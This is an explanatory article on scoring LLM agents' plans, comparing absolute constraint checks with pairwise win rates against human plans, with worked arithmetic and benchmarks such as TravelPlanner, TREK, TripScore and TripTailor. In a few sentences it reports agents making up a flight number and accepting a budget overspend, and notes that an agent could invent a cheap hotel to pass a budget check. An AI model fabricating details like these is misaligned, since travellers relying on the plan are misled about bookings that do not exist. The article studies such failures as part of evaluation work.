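# Comparing AI agents' plans with real human plans, and how this differs from absolute scoring

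## Two ways to score a plan

An LLM agent is a software system that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools such as web search or a spreadsheet program. People ask such agents to plan trips, build budgets and propose research projects. Researchers can score an agent's output on its own, against fixed checks or a scale (absolute scoring), or ask a judge whether it is better than something a person made for the same task (pairwise comparison). Both methods are much older than language models. They can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, mostly for simple arithmetic reasons.

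### Plans with an answer key, and plans without one

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, describes planning as the step that turns a high-level goal into a sequence of actions. The agent then picks an action, runs it through a tool, and stores the outcome for the next round. For a four-day city trip on a fixed budget, the plan is a timed list of trains, hotels, sights and meals.

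Some plans can be scored as right or wrong. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, each with a hidden formal model. The model lists the possible states of a small world, the actions, and the conditions under which each action is allowed. In one of these worlds, a server can take on more work only if its current load is below its capacity. A plan is valid if every action is allowed when it happens and the final state meets the goal. A program can check this without any judgement. Even the best configuration solved only 78% of the solvable tasks when it returned a whole plan at once, and no configuration solved more than 40% when it had to act step by step.

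Travel tasks can also have an answer key if they are constrained enough. According to *TREK* (2026), an earlier benchmark called NATURAL PLAN scored trip plans by exact match with an expected answer, and every model it covered scored below 5% on ten-city trips. *TREK* is also a travel benchmark. It uses a program instead of a model judge to check each plan against fixed rules, and a human-verified solution shows that full marks are possible.

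Most of what people want from a plan can be achieved in more than one way. Two families with the same budget and four days to travel could both have a very good trip without visiting any of the same sights. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares generated itineraries with real ones, gives this as the reason for not requiring a match with the real itinerary. For research plans, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) points out that carrying out the plan would in principle be a better test than any reader's opinion. But that takes months of work for each plan, so a person or program has to score the written plan instead.

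### Scoring an output alone

Absolute scoring comes in three main forms. Constraint checks are the strictest. The benchmark's designers list conditions that every acceptable plan must meet, such as staying within budget or not booking the same restaurant twice, and a script tests each one. The main result is usually a pass rate, the share of plans that meet every required condition. TravelPlanner, a widely used travel benchmark, has 13 such constraints, and *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) states that a plan passes only if it meets all 13. This requirement lowers pass rates sharply. If a system met each constraint 95% of the time and its failures were independent, only about 51% of its plans would pass.

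A rubric is a written list of items, each of which an output meets or fails. The items can include things that no script could detect, such as whether a research plan deals with an obvious confounder, so a person or a model has to read the output. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a language model grades research plans item by item. Each research goal has its own rubric, which the plan's author never sees.

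A rating is a single overall score. For *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, annotators rated each response from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect).

None of these methods requires a human-made plan, and a failed check shows the developer what to fix. But checks and rubrics cover only what their designers thought to write down. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried detailed rubrics for each project in *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of real freelance projects, but gave them up because they were often insufficient. A piece of design work could satisfy the items in its rubric and still fall short of professional standards. An overall rating can account for what a rubric missed, but one rater may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and the same rater's standards may drift over an afternoon.

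### Scoring an output against a person's

Pairwise comparison removes the rating scale, so the judge doesn't have to decide what a 4 means. Researchers give the agent a task that a person has already done, and keep that person's work as the reference. A judge then sees both outputs, ideally unlabelled and in random order, and picks the better one or calls a tie. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, showed unlabelled deliverables (the finished files that a task asks for) to experts from the relevant occupation. The result is how often the agent's work beat what a professional handed in, which has a concrete meaning that a score of 4.2 out of 5 lacks.

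A model judge may be easier to mislead when comparing two plans than when scoring one on its own. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that distracting features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the generated output wins. Suppose a system has W wins, T ties and L losses over n tasks, so that n = W + T + L. Ties complicate the definition, and they are common with good systems. Researchers treat them in three ways, and the choice can change the reported win rate a lot.

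| How a tie counts | Win rate | With 30 wins, 40 ties, 30 losses | What 50% means |
|---|---|---|---|
| As nothing | W / n | 30% | The system beats the reference outright on half of the tasks |
| As half a win | (W + T/2) / n | 50% | The system has as many wins as losses |
| As a success | (W + T) / n | 70% | The system loses on half of the tasks, and may have won none |

A score of 50% is the break-even point only if ties count as half a success. If there are any ties, an agent at 50% is ahead of the human plans when ties count as zero and behind them when ties count as full successes. An agent that copied the human plans exactly, and so tied every time, would score 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on whether ties count as zero, half or full successes.

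Each of these rules answers a different question. *Command A* uses the half-win rule, which suits a contest between two models because their win rates then add up to 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues lead with wins plus ties, and the Remote Labor Index's automation rate also treats a tie as a success. That makes sense if the question is whether a client could have used the agent instead of the freelancer, because equally good work will do. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, applies the same rule to dollar values, crediting a system with a task's full value for a win or a tie and nothing for a loss. Outright wins are the right measure of whether agents *improve* on professionals.

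Win rates can also mislead when ties are dropped. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists this as one of the standard ways to handle ties. Because dropped ties no longer count toward the total, a system with 10 wins, 85 ties and 5 losses has a win rate of 67%, although it beat the reference on only 10% of tasks.

### Better on average, or better more often

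A win rate and an average score can lead to different conclusions, even when everyone agrees on how to count ties. Suppose there are four tasks and we know the true quality of every output on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Wins only | Ties as half | Wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | | | |
| System A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
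| System B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 25% | 62.5% | 100% |

The same eight outputs rank A and B differently depending on how they are scored. B has the higher mean rating. A has more outright wins, 75% against 25%, and still leads if ties count as half. If ties count as full successes, B leads with 100% against 75%.

The two measures disagree because of task 4, where A's plan was close to useless. The win rate counts that plan as one loss, as it would a near miss, because it doesn't measure the size of a win or loss. If A had scored 3 on that task instead of 1, its mean would rise to 4.5, above B's, but its win rate would stay at 75% under every rule. The size of a loss matters to a traveller, since three slightly nicer holidays may not make up for one with no hotel.

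Counting only wins also gives too much weight to small margins. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* gives an example from ordinary machine learning, where one algorithm had an accuracy of 0.525 on a dataset and its rival had 0.524. This win counts as much as the same algorithm's win over another rival that scored 0.455. But when the data were split into four parts, the two close rivals each won on two. The paper's remedy is to count such small differences as ties.

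Win-loss scoring can reflect some of the size of each gap. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper behind a public site where people vote between chatbots, describes a procedure in which a win earned 10 points, a tie 5 and a loss 0, and a "significant" win or loss counted three times. If we treat A's collapse on task 4 of the table as a significant loss and all other gaps as ordinary, A has three wins and the equivalent of three losses, for an average of 5.0. B has one win and three ties, so it scores higher, with an average of 6.25.

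There is a fair case for ignoring how much better one plan is than another. Averaging ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, and nobody has shown that raters use the scale that way. The size of the difference may also matter little in practice. In *Command A*, annotators could mark one response as "much" or only "slightly" better, and using this detail did not change the ranking of the models. But those were chat models, whose responses are rarely catastrophic. For agents that can book the wrong flight or deliver a corrupt file, it would be safer to report bad failures separately.

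### A win rate depends on the reference

The psychologist Louis Thurstone put judgements between pairs on a mathematical footing in 1927. The model that most people now use came from Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and gave it their names, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, recount. The Bradley-Terry model gives every contender a single quality score, q, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

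P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(q_model - q_human)))

If the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the model wins half the time. If the model stays the same but the human reference is replaced by one whose quality is one unit lower, the gap becomes 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and the probability that the model wins rises to 1/1.37, or about 73%. A reference one unit better than the original would lower the same model's probability to 27%.

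A win rate against humans measures the difference between an agent and the human reference, so a high figure can come from a strong agent or a weak reference. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) states this formally: only the differences between scores are identifiable in the Bradley-Terry model, because adding ten to every q leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A 50% win rate against experienced professionals is therefore a different achievement from 50% against hurried freelancers, and readers can't interpret a benchmark's figures without knowing who made the references and how. Patwardhan and colleagues count it as an advantage of their method that they could later replace the human baseline with ever stronger models and keep measuring, but the meaning of 50% would change with each replacement.

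The formula doesn't allow for ties. One fix, from Rao and Kupper in 1967, adds a threshold, so that the judge calls a tie when the perceived gap is too small. If the threshold is half a unit, two evenly matched contenders tie on about 24% of tasks, and the model's win rate is 38%, 50% or 62%, depending on whether ties count as losses, half-wins or wins. If the reference is one unit weaker, those figures become 62%, 72% and 82%. Weakening the reference by one unit therefore raises the win rate about as much as switching from the strictest tie rule to the most generous. It is unsettled how well such fixes match real data. Ameli and colleagues found that the standard tie models, which use one tie setting for all pairs, missed the observed ties on *Chatbot Arena* by more than 10%, and they built a more flexible version.

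A more basic assumption is that quality can be expressed as a single number. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* warns that fitting scores to such preferences can distort the ranking.

Elo ratings use the same idea on another scale. The probability of a win is 1 / (1 + 10^(-gap/400)), so a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of q equals about 174 Elo points. Chess federations update ratings after each game, so the ratings depend on the order of play. *Chatbot Arena*, which rates language models, already has all the results, so it switched to fitting them all at once. The zero point is again arbitrary. Mazeika and colleagues set their human baseline at 1,000, so an agent with 800 points should match or beat the human on about 24% of projects, and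 one with 600 on about 9%. The researchers include ties in this probability to keep it consistent with the automation rate.

A reference can also be too good or too bad to be useful. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 language models in turn as the reference for all the others on 750 user requests. They measured how well each resulting ranking correlated with the ranking they got by comparing every possible pair, where 1 means the two orders agree completely. The correlation reached 0.96 with a middling model as the reference, but fell to 0.82 with o3, the strongest of the 22. This is because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, and those requests couldn't be used to tell which of the other models was better.

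Their references were models, but the same arithmetic applies to human references. If professionals beat every agent nearly every time, the win rate shows how far agents are from professionals but shows little about which agent is ahead. Mazeika and colleagues had this problem when they launched the Remote Labor Index, so they also had evaluators compare agents with each other.

### How much of it is chance

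A win rate from a limited number of tasks is an estimate. If w is the win rate as a fraction and each of n tasks ends in either success or failure, its standard error is:

sqrt(w(1 - w) / n)

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). For a win rate of 50% over 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the width of that interval takes 400 tasks. The formula needs a reasonably large number of tasks. In the worked example, system B won or tied on all four tasks, so the formula would give its combined rate of wins and ties an absurd standard error of zero.

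In comparisons with humans, the formula overstates the error if ties count as half, because the scores are no longer all 0 or 1. With 30 wins, 40 ties and 30 losses, it gives a standard error of 5 points, but the true figure is about 3.9. The formula can also understate the error when the same task is judged repeatedly. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times per task and had three graders look at each sample, which makes 1,980 comparisons over 220 tasks. For 1,980 comparisons and a win rate of 50%, the formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points. But the nine verdicts on each task are not independent, and if they always agreed, the correct figure would be 3.4 points. Miller's correction for such clusters gives a figure between the two, depending on how much the verdicts agree. On one reading-comprehension test, it tripled the standard error.

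The formula accounts only for random variation in which tasks were sampled. A biased judge or a poor reference shifts the win rate, and adding tasks doesn't correct that shift.

Telling two agents apart takes even more data. Suppose one system comes out ahead on 55% of the tasks where the two get different verdicts against the reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that an 80% chance of detecting that this system is better requires 617 such tasks. With a reference as dominant as o3, only 45% of verdicts differ, so the comparison needs 1,372 tasks in all. GDPval's open set has 220 tasks, and the Remote Labor Index has 240 projects.

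## TravelPlanner and its successors: itineraries scored by constraint checks

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that scores itineraries entirely by constraint checks. Its early results are now outdated, but most later travel tests borrow from its design, and researchers were still publishing scores on it in November 2026.

### The sandbox and the requests

An agent receives a request, such as a three-day trip from Detroit to San Diego for one person with a $3,000 budget. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. The agent has up to 30 steps to search a database of about four million records, nearly all of them flights, and then it writes the plan. The database never changes, so every agent sees the same prices.

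TravelPlanner has 1,225 requests, 1,000 of them in the test set. Twenty graduate students wrote the human plans, one for each request, and Xie and colleagues accepted a plan only if it passed every check. They then reset each budget using the cost of the student's plan, because a loose budget would have made the task too easy. The human plans show that every request can be met, but nobody compares the agents' plans with them. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives the human score on TravelPlanner as 100%. The score is 100% because Xie and colleagues accepted only plans that passed, so it doesn't measure how well people plan trips.

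The checks cover eight "commonsense" constraints, which apply to every trip whether or not the traveller mentions them, and up to five "hard" constraints, which come from the request. GPT-4-Turbo first converts the written plan into a structured list of transport, meals, sights and lodging for each day, and a script then tests that list. *TREK* points out that the score therefore still depends on a language model for the conversion.

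### One itinerary through the checks

In one published failure, a party of three wants to travel from Daytona Beach to Atlanta for three days on $2,100. They want an entire home that accepts children under 10, and they can't fly. The agent chose a home that bans children under 10 and requires a stay of at least three nights, but a three-day trip has only two. Xie and colleagues describe only these two violations, so the plan's passes on the other checks in the table are assumptions.

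| Constraint | What the script looks for | Atlanta plan |
|---|---|---|
| *Commonsense* | | |
| Within sandbox | Every flight, home, restaurant and sight is in the database | Pass |
| Complete information | No missing essentials, such as a night without lodging | Pass |
| Within current city | Each day's activities are in that day's city | Pass |
| Reasonable city route | The order of cities makes sense | Pass |
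| Diverse restaurants | No restaurant appears twice | Pass |
| Diverse attractions | No sight appears twice | Pass |
| Non-conflicting transport | No mixing of, say, flights and the traveller's own car | Pass |
| Minimum nights | The stay is as long as the lodging requires | **Fail** |
| *Hard* | | |
| Budget | Total cost is at most $2,100 | Pass |
| Room rule | Children under 10 are allowed | **Fail** |
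| Room type | The party has the entire home | Pass |
| Cuisine | Not requested | Not applicable |
| Transport | No flights | Pass |

There are two ways to turn such results into a score. The micro pass rate pools the constraints of all plans and gives the share that the plans met:

micro = constraints met across all plans / constraints that apply across all plans

The macro pass rate is the share of plans that met every constraint in a group. The Atlanta plan met 7 of 8 commonsense constraints and 3 of 4 hard ones. Suppose there is one other plan, for a request whose only hard constraint is a budget, and it meets every constraint. Over the two plans, the micro rates are 15/16 (94%) for commonsense constraints and 4/5 (80%) for hard ones, while both macro rates are 50%. The final pass rate, the headline figure, is the share of plans that met every constraint in both groups, which is also 50%.

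The micro and macro rates can change independently. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) added a step that revised GPT-4o's plans to reduce their cost. The share of plans meeting every hard constraint rose from 50% to 60%. The micro rate for commonsense constraints fell from 88.9% to 81.1%, but the macro rate stayed at 35%, which suggests that most of the new violations were in plans that had already failed.

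According to *HiMAP-Travel*, a plan with missing or made-up information automatically fails the hard constraints too. Without this rule, an agent could stay within budget by inventing a cheap hotel.

The pass rate does not distinguish between small and large failures. For the Detroit request, an agent produced a plan costing $3,247, tried a cheaper lunch and then a cheaper breakfast, and stopped at $3,216, reasoning that a slight overspend might be acceptable. Many travellers would agree, since the plan was only 7% over budget. But it gets the same failing result as another published plan, in which the agent found no flights and made one up with the number F1234567. *TREK* uses a graded budget score that falls exponentially with the overspend, which would give the Detroit plan about 0.75 out of 1. However, a plan still needs a full 1 on every check to count towards *TREK*'s headline figure.

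### From 0.6% to 97%

GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the original tests, passed on 0.6% of requests when it had to find the information itself and 4.4% when Xie and colleagues supplied it. In this easier setting, its micro rate for commonsense constraints was 80.6%, but its macro rate was only 15.2%. It almost never chose an unreasonable route or repeated a sight. It mostly failed on minimum-night rules and the budget, which depend on several days at once.

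Gundawar and colleagues left the model unchanged and added external verifiers, which are programs that check a draft and report each fault. The model then tries again, for up to ten rounds. On the 180 validation requests, with the information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%. The fair baseline is therefore 4.4%, not the better-known 0.6%. The verifiers checked the same constraints that the benchmark uses for scoring. This is reasonable engineering, because a real booking service can also check a budget, but it means the pass rate mostly measures how well a model repairs faults that a program has already found.

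Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, took the planning away from the language model altogether. The model translates the request into code, and the code passes the constraints to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. For a five-day trip to two cities there are three journeys, on days d1, d2 and d3:

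d1 = 1, d3 = 5, 1 < d2 < 5

If the home in the first city requires at least three nights, the code adds d2 − d1 ≥ 3, which leaves only d2 = 4. The second city then gets one night, so its lodging must accept one-night stays. Another inequality keeps the total cost of journeys, meals and rooms within the budget. The solver either finds a combination that meets every condition or proves that none exists.

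The system can pass nearly every check because a solver of this kind, given enough time, is certain to find a plan if there is one. Hao and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per request, and only 1.3% of requests ran out of time. The guarantee covers only the constraints as the language model wrote them, so if the code leaves out the rule about pets, the solver can return a formally verified plan with lodging that doesn't allow them. With GPT-4 doing the translation, the system passed on 90.2% of the 1,000 test requests, and with Claude 3 Opus on 93.9%. The 97.0% result came from GPT-4 with an extra step, in which it first summarised the request in a fixed form. Hao and colleagues left this result out of their main comparison because the instructions for the form give the model additional hints about the task. OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger model, passed on 10.0% of the validation requests when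 planning without a solver.

### Would anyone want the trip?

In the five-day example without the three-night rule, d2 could be 2, 3 or 4. The solver doesn't rank these values, although a traveller may care a lot whether the second city gets one night or three. A solver can also minimise or maximise a quantity such as cost, but somebody first has to write a formula for what makes a trip good.

One of the students' plans passes all the checks despite its very long drives, because no check limits driving time. The plan is for five people with pets who want to see three cities in Colorado in a week, starting from Indianapolis. On the first day they drive for 19 hours and 21 minutes and then go out to dinner. On the last day they have breakfast in Denver and drive for another 15 and a half hours. In Grand Junction they stay at "Lovely 1 BD on the Upper West Side", because Xie and colleagues assigned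 real rental listings to cities at random. Xie and colleagues also assigned restaurants at random and made up the air fares by multiplying distance by a random factor. Such data can be used to test whether an agent respects a budget, but it would be hard to ask real travellers which of two such trips they'd rather take.

*CRAFT* (2026), a paper on route planning, excludes TravelPlanner-style tests for a related reason. These tests take travel times from a table, so a system can get full marks without producing a route.

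### Constraint tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks have harder checks, so their pass rates aren't comparable with TravelPlanner's. *WorldTravel* (2026) has 150 tasks in five European cities, with an average of more than 15 linked constraints per task. Each visit has to fit an available entry slot, last a minimum time, and leave room for the journey to the next stop plus a buffer for queues and security, so one bad choice in the morning can make the afternoon's plan unworkable. For example, if a museum visit ends at 12:00, the journey takes 25 minutes and the next place needs a 30-minute buffer, the next visit can't start before 12:55.

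GPT-5.2 did best, producing feasible plans for 32.67% of tasks when given the details as text and 19.33% when it had to read them from screenshots of webpages. People managed 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks. Among feasible plans, GPT-5.2 did about as well as people at working out costs and choosing the right hotel (85.34% against 84.76%), so the gap is mainly in timing. The designers blocked entry slots until many tasks had only one valid itinerary. This makes the score dependable but leaves little room for one plan to be better than another in a way a traveller would notice.

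Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TravelEval*, argue that a plan can meet every constraint and still zigzag across a city. They score plans for 1,150 requests on 22 metrics in six groups: accuracy, compliance, use of time, geography, economy and usefulness to the traveller. They also simulate the whole trip, including estimated queues. They draw on real trips for one figure, the typical number of sights per day, which they took from travellers' published accounts.

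Their baselines are two rule-based programs, not human plans. One puts the traveller's experience first and may overspend, while the other keeps strictly to the budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best language model overall, stayed within budget on 31.10% of requests, and GPT-4o did so on 38.26%. Claude Code, an agent that can run tools, reached 57% with a slightly newer Claude model. Both rule-based programs did better, with 62.73% for the one allowed to overspend and 92.17% for the strict one. But the program allowed to overspend scored higher on the measures of usefulness, and the 22 metrics don't show which program's trips people would prefer.

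*Trip+* (2026) tests planning over a conversation in which the traveller's needs change. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best valid plans, but a much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, was better at deciding whether to plan, ask a question or report that the request was impossible.

Of these tests, *TREK* includes results for the newest model. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of 533 solvable tasks. The median of the 15 agents was 6.6%, and the weakest solved none. Models have improved since then, so the best agents would probably score above 46.2% now.

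*TREK* also shows the strengths of this kind of scoring. Its scoring program gives the same result every time and is free to rerun, whereas each new round of human comparisons takes people's time. The separate checks also show that GPT-5.6 invented no facts on 94.9% of tasks, and that its worst problem by far was missing needs that the traveller implied but didn't state, such as facilities for an elderly guest. It missed at least some of these on 53.7% of the tasks where they applied, though that figure depends partly on the designers' own lists of which facilities each type of traveller needs.

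A script checks every flight number in an itinerary, while a person comparing two polished itineraries might not look up any. Absolute scoring also works for requests that can't be met, where there is no valid human itinerary to compare with. *TREK* includes 267 of these requests, and GPT-5.6 refused 97% of them and gave the right reason.

An itinerary can get full marks on automatic checks and still have room for improvement. All of *TREK*'s final reference plans score a perfect 1 on these checks, but fifteen annotators gave the reference plans an average of 4.25 out of 5 for realism and whether a traveller could carry them out.

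### TripScore: a fixed score learned from comparisons

*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods. The team works with the travel company Trip.com and has logs of more than 300,000 requests to a planning service. In these logs, only 22.4% of users ticked detailed constraints of the kind that TravelPlanner assumes. Another 39.3% gave just a destination and a length of stay, and 38.3% described what they wanted in their own words.

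TripScore begins with checks. A plan with a broken format or invented details gets −3, and one that breaks commonsense rules, such as visiting a museum when it's closed, gets 0. A plan that passes both sets of checks gets 2 points plus a bonus for quality:

score = 2 + w3 × (average of seven quality measures) + w4 × (average of up to four preference measures)

The quality measures include how closely the sights cluster together and whether the plan includes famous landmarks. Both averages are weighted, with 13 weights in total. The formula scores each plan on its own, but the researchers derived its weights from pairwise comparisons. Three travel experts from a pool of 203 judged each of 1,468 pairs of feasible plans. The researchers then searched for the weights that most often gave the higher score to the plan the majority preferred.

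It agrees with the experts' majority on 60.29% of pairs, a modest improvement over the 50% expected from guessing. The 95% confidence interval on the validation pairs ran from 53% to 67%. A Bradley-Terry model using the same 13 features did slightly worse, at 58.20%.

The experts also disagreed with each other, which limits what any formula could achieve. Two experts gave the same answer 71.69% of the time. Suppose that every pair has a true answer out of three (one plan, the other, or neither), that an expert gives it with probability r, and that mistakes are spread evenly over the other two answers. Two experts then agree with probability

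r² + (1 − r)² / 2

and setting this to 71.69% gives r = 83.9%. Under the same assumptions, TripScore's 60.29% corresponds to finding the true answer 68.9% of the time, or about 82% of the experts' own rate. This is probably generous. The published numbers match a correction that treats each label as one expert's opinion, but the labels were majority votes, which are more reliable. By the same model, a majority of three is right about 96% of the time, and using that figure would bring the 82% down to roughly 74%.

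A language model can agree with experts nearly as often as TripScore does, without any learned weights. When Qu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two plans was better, it agreed with the experts on 60.09% of pairs. TripScore, with the same model rating the subjective items, agreed on 61.22%. When Gemini rated each plan separately, agreement fell to 51.17%, mostly because it often gave both plans the same rating. Excluding those ties raises agreement to 61.24%.

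The strongest evidence that checks matter to travellers comes from a live trial. Qu and colleagues trained a fairly small open model using only the rule-based part of TripScore, and Trip.com tested it against the commercial model it had been using. Across about 540,000 itineraries, users accepted 16.1% of the new model's plans and 7.35% of the old one's. The two models differed in more than this training, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the rules.

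The rules work much less well when people describe a trip in their own words. Two solver-based systems running on GPT-5.4 produced properly formed plans for only 13% and 2% of such requests, because they turned vague wishes into strict conditions. Scoring by rules has the same weakness. Qu and colleagues ranked the planning systems by the rules alone and by the full score. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.85 for the simpler requests but −0.07 for requests in the user's own words. Dropping a single item from the full score, whether the plan did what the user had asked for, was enough to cut the correlation to 0.01. A language model scores that item by reading the request and the plan, because no script does.

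## TripTailor: how generated itineraries are compared with real ones

TripTailor uses a human plan as the standard to beat, whereas TravelPlanner uses human plans only to show that every request has a solution. Shen and colleagues at Fudan University published TripTailor in the Findings of the 2025 ACL conference on computational linguistics. Hao and colleagues had already reached a 97% pass rate with a solver, so Shen's team wanted to know whether a system that meets nearly every constraint can also compete with a trip that a person has carefully designed. They kept the scripted checks and added a comparison with a travel agency's itinerary.

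### Where the real itineraries come from

The sandbox is a closed database of 40 popular tourist cities in China. It holds 5,622 attractions, 89,224 hotels, 422,120 restaurants, and a week of transport records (28,832 for trains and 15,110 for flights). The data come from the open internet, so hotels are listed in their real cities, unlike the rentals in TravelPlanner. TripTailor includes an attraction only if it has one of the top two grades in China's official rating system or appears in a verified travel plan, and it excludes hotels and restaurants with no price, category or rating. On average, each city has about 140 attractions and more than 10,000 restaurants.

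The real itineraries are self-guided tours from online travel agencies. The researchers picked tours with detailed descriptions and high ratings, so the reference is a well-reviewed commercial product rather than an ordinary traveller's own plan.

Suppose a travel agency lists a three-day trip to Chongqing, with old streets, a history museum, a river cruise and three other sights. The listing doesn't cover the journey there and back, and it leaves two dinners open.

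The researchers first assign a departure city and a day of the week at random, in this case Beijing and a Friday. The departure city is one of ten major cities, because many smaller ones have no direct connection between them. The researchers then use the sandbox to add a flight or train in each direction. For each missing meal, they find a suitable restaurant near the place the traveller has just visited. They list the places in each time slot and add prices, categories and descriptions from the database. Finally, a language model rewrites everything as a readable plan with an explicit timeline. It can shift times slightly so that the day runs naturally, but it isn't supposed to fill gaps from its own knowledge.

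The agency therefore chose only the sights and their order in the "real" plan, while the people who built the benchmark supplied the journeys, some of the restaurants and the wording. The rewriting probably makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because a language model wrote both texts and a judge can't easily recognise the human plan by its prose.

### The request comes last

TripTailor derives each traveller request from a finished itinerary. The researchers extract the itinerary's dates, length and hotel class, and work out its meal prices and overall budget. They give these details and the itinerary to a language model, which writes the request that a traveller might have made.

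The request must be one first-person paragraph. It must repeat the budget, meal price range, trip length and travel days exactly, and state whether the pace should be relaxed, moderate or packed. It can mention kinds of sights and food but can't name a particular hotel, restaurant, attraction or district. For the Chongqing trip, the imaginary traveller might want three days from Beijing for 3,600 yuan, leaving on Friday morning and returning on Sunday evening. They'd like a midscale hotel, meals at 50 to 100 yuan a person, old neighbourhoods, local history, spicy food and a relaxed pace.

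This method gives every request a real plan that fits it, which would be hard to do if the requests were written first. But it also favours the real plan, because the request describes that plan. The requests are also unusually detailed. Qu and colleagues, who list TripTailor's requests as AI-generated, found that most users of their own service specified far less.

The researchers check each plan's feasibility and rationality, regenerate any day with missing or flawed entries, and discard the plan if the problems persist. A language model then scores how well the plan matches the request, and the researchers remove the plan if a rewritten request still scores badly. For the test set, people also review the key details by hand, looking for problems like sightseeing after the journey home, too little time to catch a flight, and activities in the middle of the night.

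The benchmark has 3,145 training items and 703 test items. Shen and colleagues classify the 354 test trips that last two or three days as easy and the 349 that last four to seven days as hard. Only 37 of the hard trips last six or seven days.

### What the agent receives

In most of the experiments, the researchers give the agent the options in advance instead of having it search for them. They do this to test planning, and because agents on TravelPlanner did much worse when they also had to gather the information.

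The agent gets 50 attractions in the destination city for a trip of two to five days, 60 for six days and 70 for seven. It also gets eight restaurants per day of travel, at least half of them within the requested price range, and ten hotels, at least half of which match the requested class and price. Finally, it gets all the relevant flights and trains for the two travel days. For the Chongqing trip, the agent would therefore choose from 50 attractions, 24 restaurants and 10 hotels.

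Most of these options are chosen at random, but they always include every place in the real plan. This guarantees that a feasible plan exists, and means that an agent could in principle rebuild the real trip, although it isn't told which options belong to it. If the real plan visits six attractions, there are about 16 million ways to choose six from 50, ignoring the order of visits.

Each attraction entry gives a rating, a price, opening hours, a recommended length of visit and a short description. In the sample that Shen and colleagues published, these entries have no addresses or coordinates. The restaurant entries name the five nearest attractions, so an agent can work out some of the geography from these. For the rest, it relies on information about the city from the model's training.

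The exception is the researchers' own baseline, a workflow that breaks the job into fixed steps, roughly as a person might. It identifies the transport between the cities, then a language model ranks the attractions by how well they suit the traveller and drafts an itinerary from the best ones. Finally, the workflow uses map positions to find restaurants near those attractions and a centrally located hotel. A model asked for a whole plan in one go has to handle all these steps at once.

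### Seven checks

TripTailor evaluates a plan's feasibility (whether the trip is possible and complete), rationality (whether it's sensible), and personalization (whether it suits the person who asked). As in TravelPlanner, a language model turns the plan into a structured list, and a script then checks feasibility and rationality.

The table shows the seven checks, with results for an invented plan that an agent might produce for the Chongqing request.

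| Layer | Check | The agent's Chongqing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Everything in the plan exists in the sandbox | All places and both flights match |
| Feasibility | No key information is missing | Both nights have a hotel |
| Rationality | No restaurant appears twice | Five different restaurants |
| Rationality | Meal prices are in the requested range | 55 to 95 yuan |
| Rationality | No attraction appears twice | Six different attractions |
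| Rationality | Each visit has a suitable length | Museum: 2.5 hours, with 2 to 3 recommended |
| Rationality | Total cost is within the budget | 3,480 of 3,600 yuan |

A plan has to pass both feasibility checks to count as feasible and all five of the others to count as rational. It is also infeasible if the agent doesn't produce a valid result within 30 steps. TripTailor adds the checks on meal prices and visit lengths to TravelPlanner's list, and the other five of the seven checks have close equivalents there.

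None of the seven checks covers opening hours, even though the database contains them, so a plan can include a museum visit after closing time and still pass. TripTailor also omits a check for clashing activities, because the average overlap was only 0.57%. TravelEval, by Chen and colleagues, lists TripTailor among the benchmarks that don't measure how well a plan uses the traveller's time.

Researchers can report a TripTailor pass rate without comparing the generated plans with real trips. *TriFlow* (Chen, Suleiman and Chen, 2025) did this for a later planning system. It reported that 97.7% of the system's plans passed all the checks, but gave no figure for how many were better than the real ones.

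### How far apart the stops are

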